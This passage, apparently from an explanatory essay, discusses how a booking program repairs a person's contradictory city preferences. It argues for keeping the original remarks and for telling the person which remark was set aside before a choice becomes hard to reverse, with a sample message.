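Keeping the original statements matters most when the person says something new. The program should then test all the originals again instead of revising the repaired order. If it had removed the tie between Cork and Dubrovnik, its order would contain D ≻ C. A person who later said that Cork is slightly nicer would seem to contradict themselves, although they had never said that Dubrovnik was better. Haret and Wallner's method also can't always run again on its own output, because it begins with a complete ranking but may return a partial one.

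The program doesn't have to mention a repair that makes no difference. While Edinburgh is available, a message about the other four cities would only be a distraction. Once the repair affects a choice, the person should learn about it before the choice becomes hard to reverse. For example:

> Edinburgh has sold out, so I've put Dubrovnik on hold until tomorrow. Your remarks about the other four cities contradict each other, so I set aside "Cork and Dubrovnik are about the same to me". Setting aside a different remark could have put Athens, Bergen or Cork first. You can change the city or any of your remarks.

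This message quotes the remark, says that the choice was a guess and names the alternatives. "Based on your preferences, we recommend Dubrovnik" would hide all of that. If the person accepts Dubrovnik without comment, the program should record only that they accepted this booking, because they may have been happy with any of the four cities or may not have read the message.
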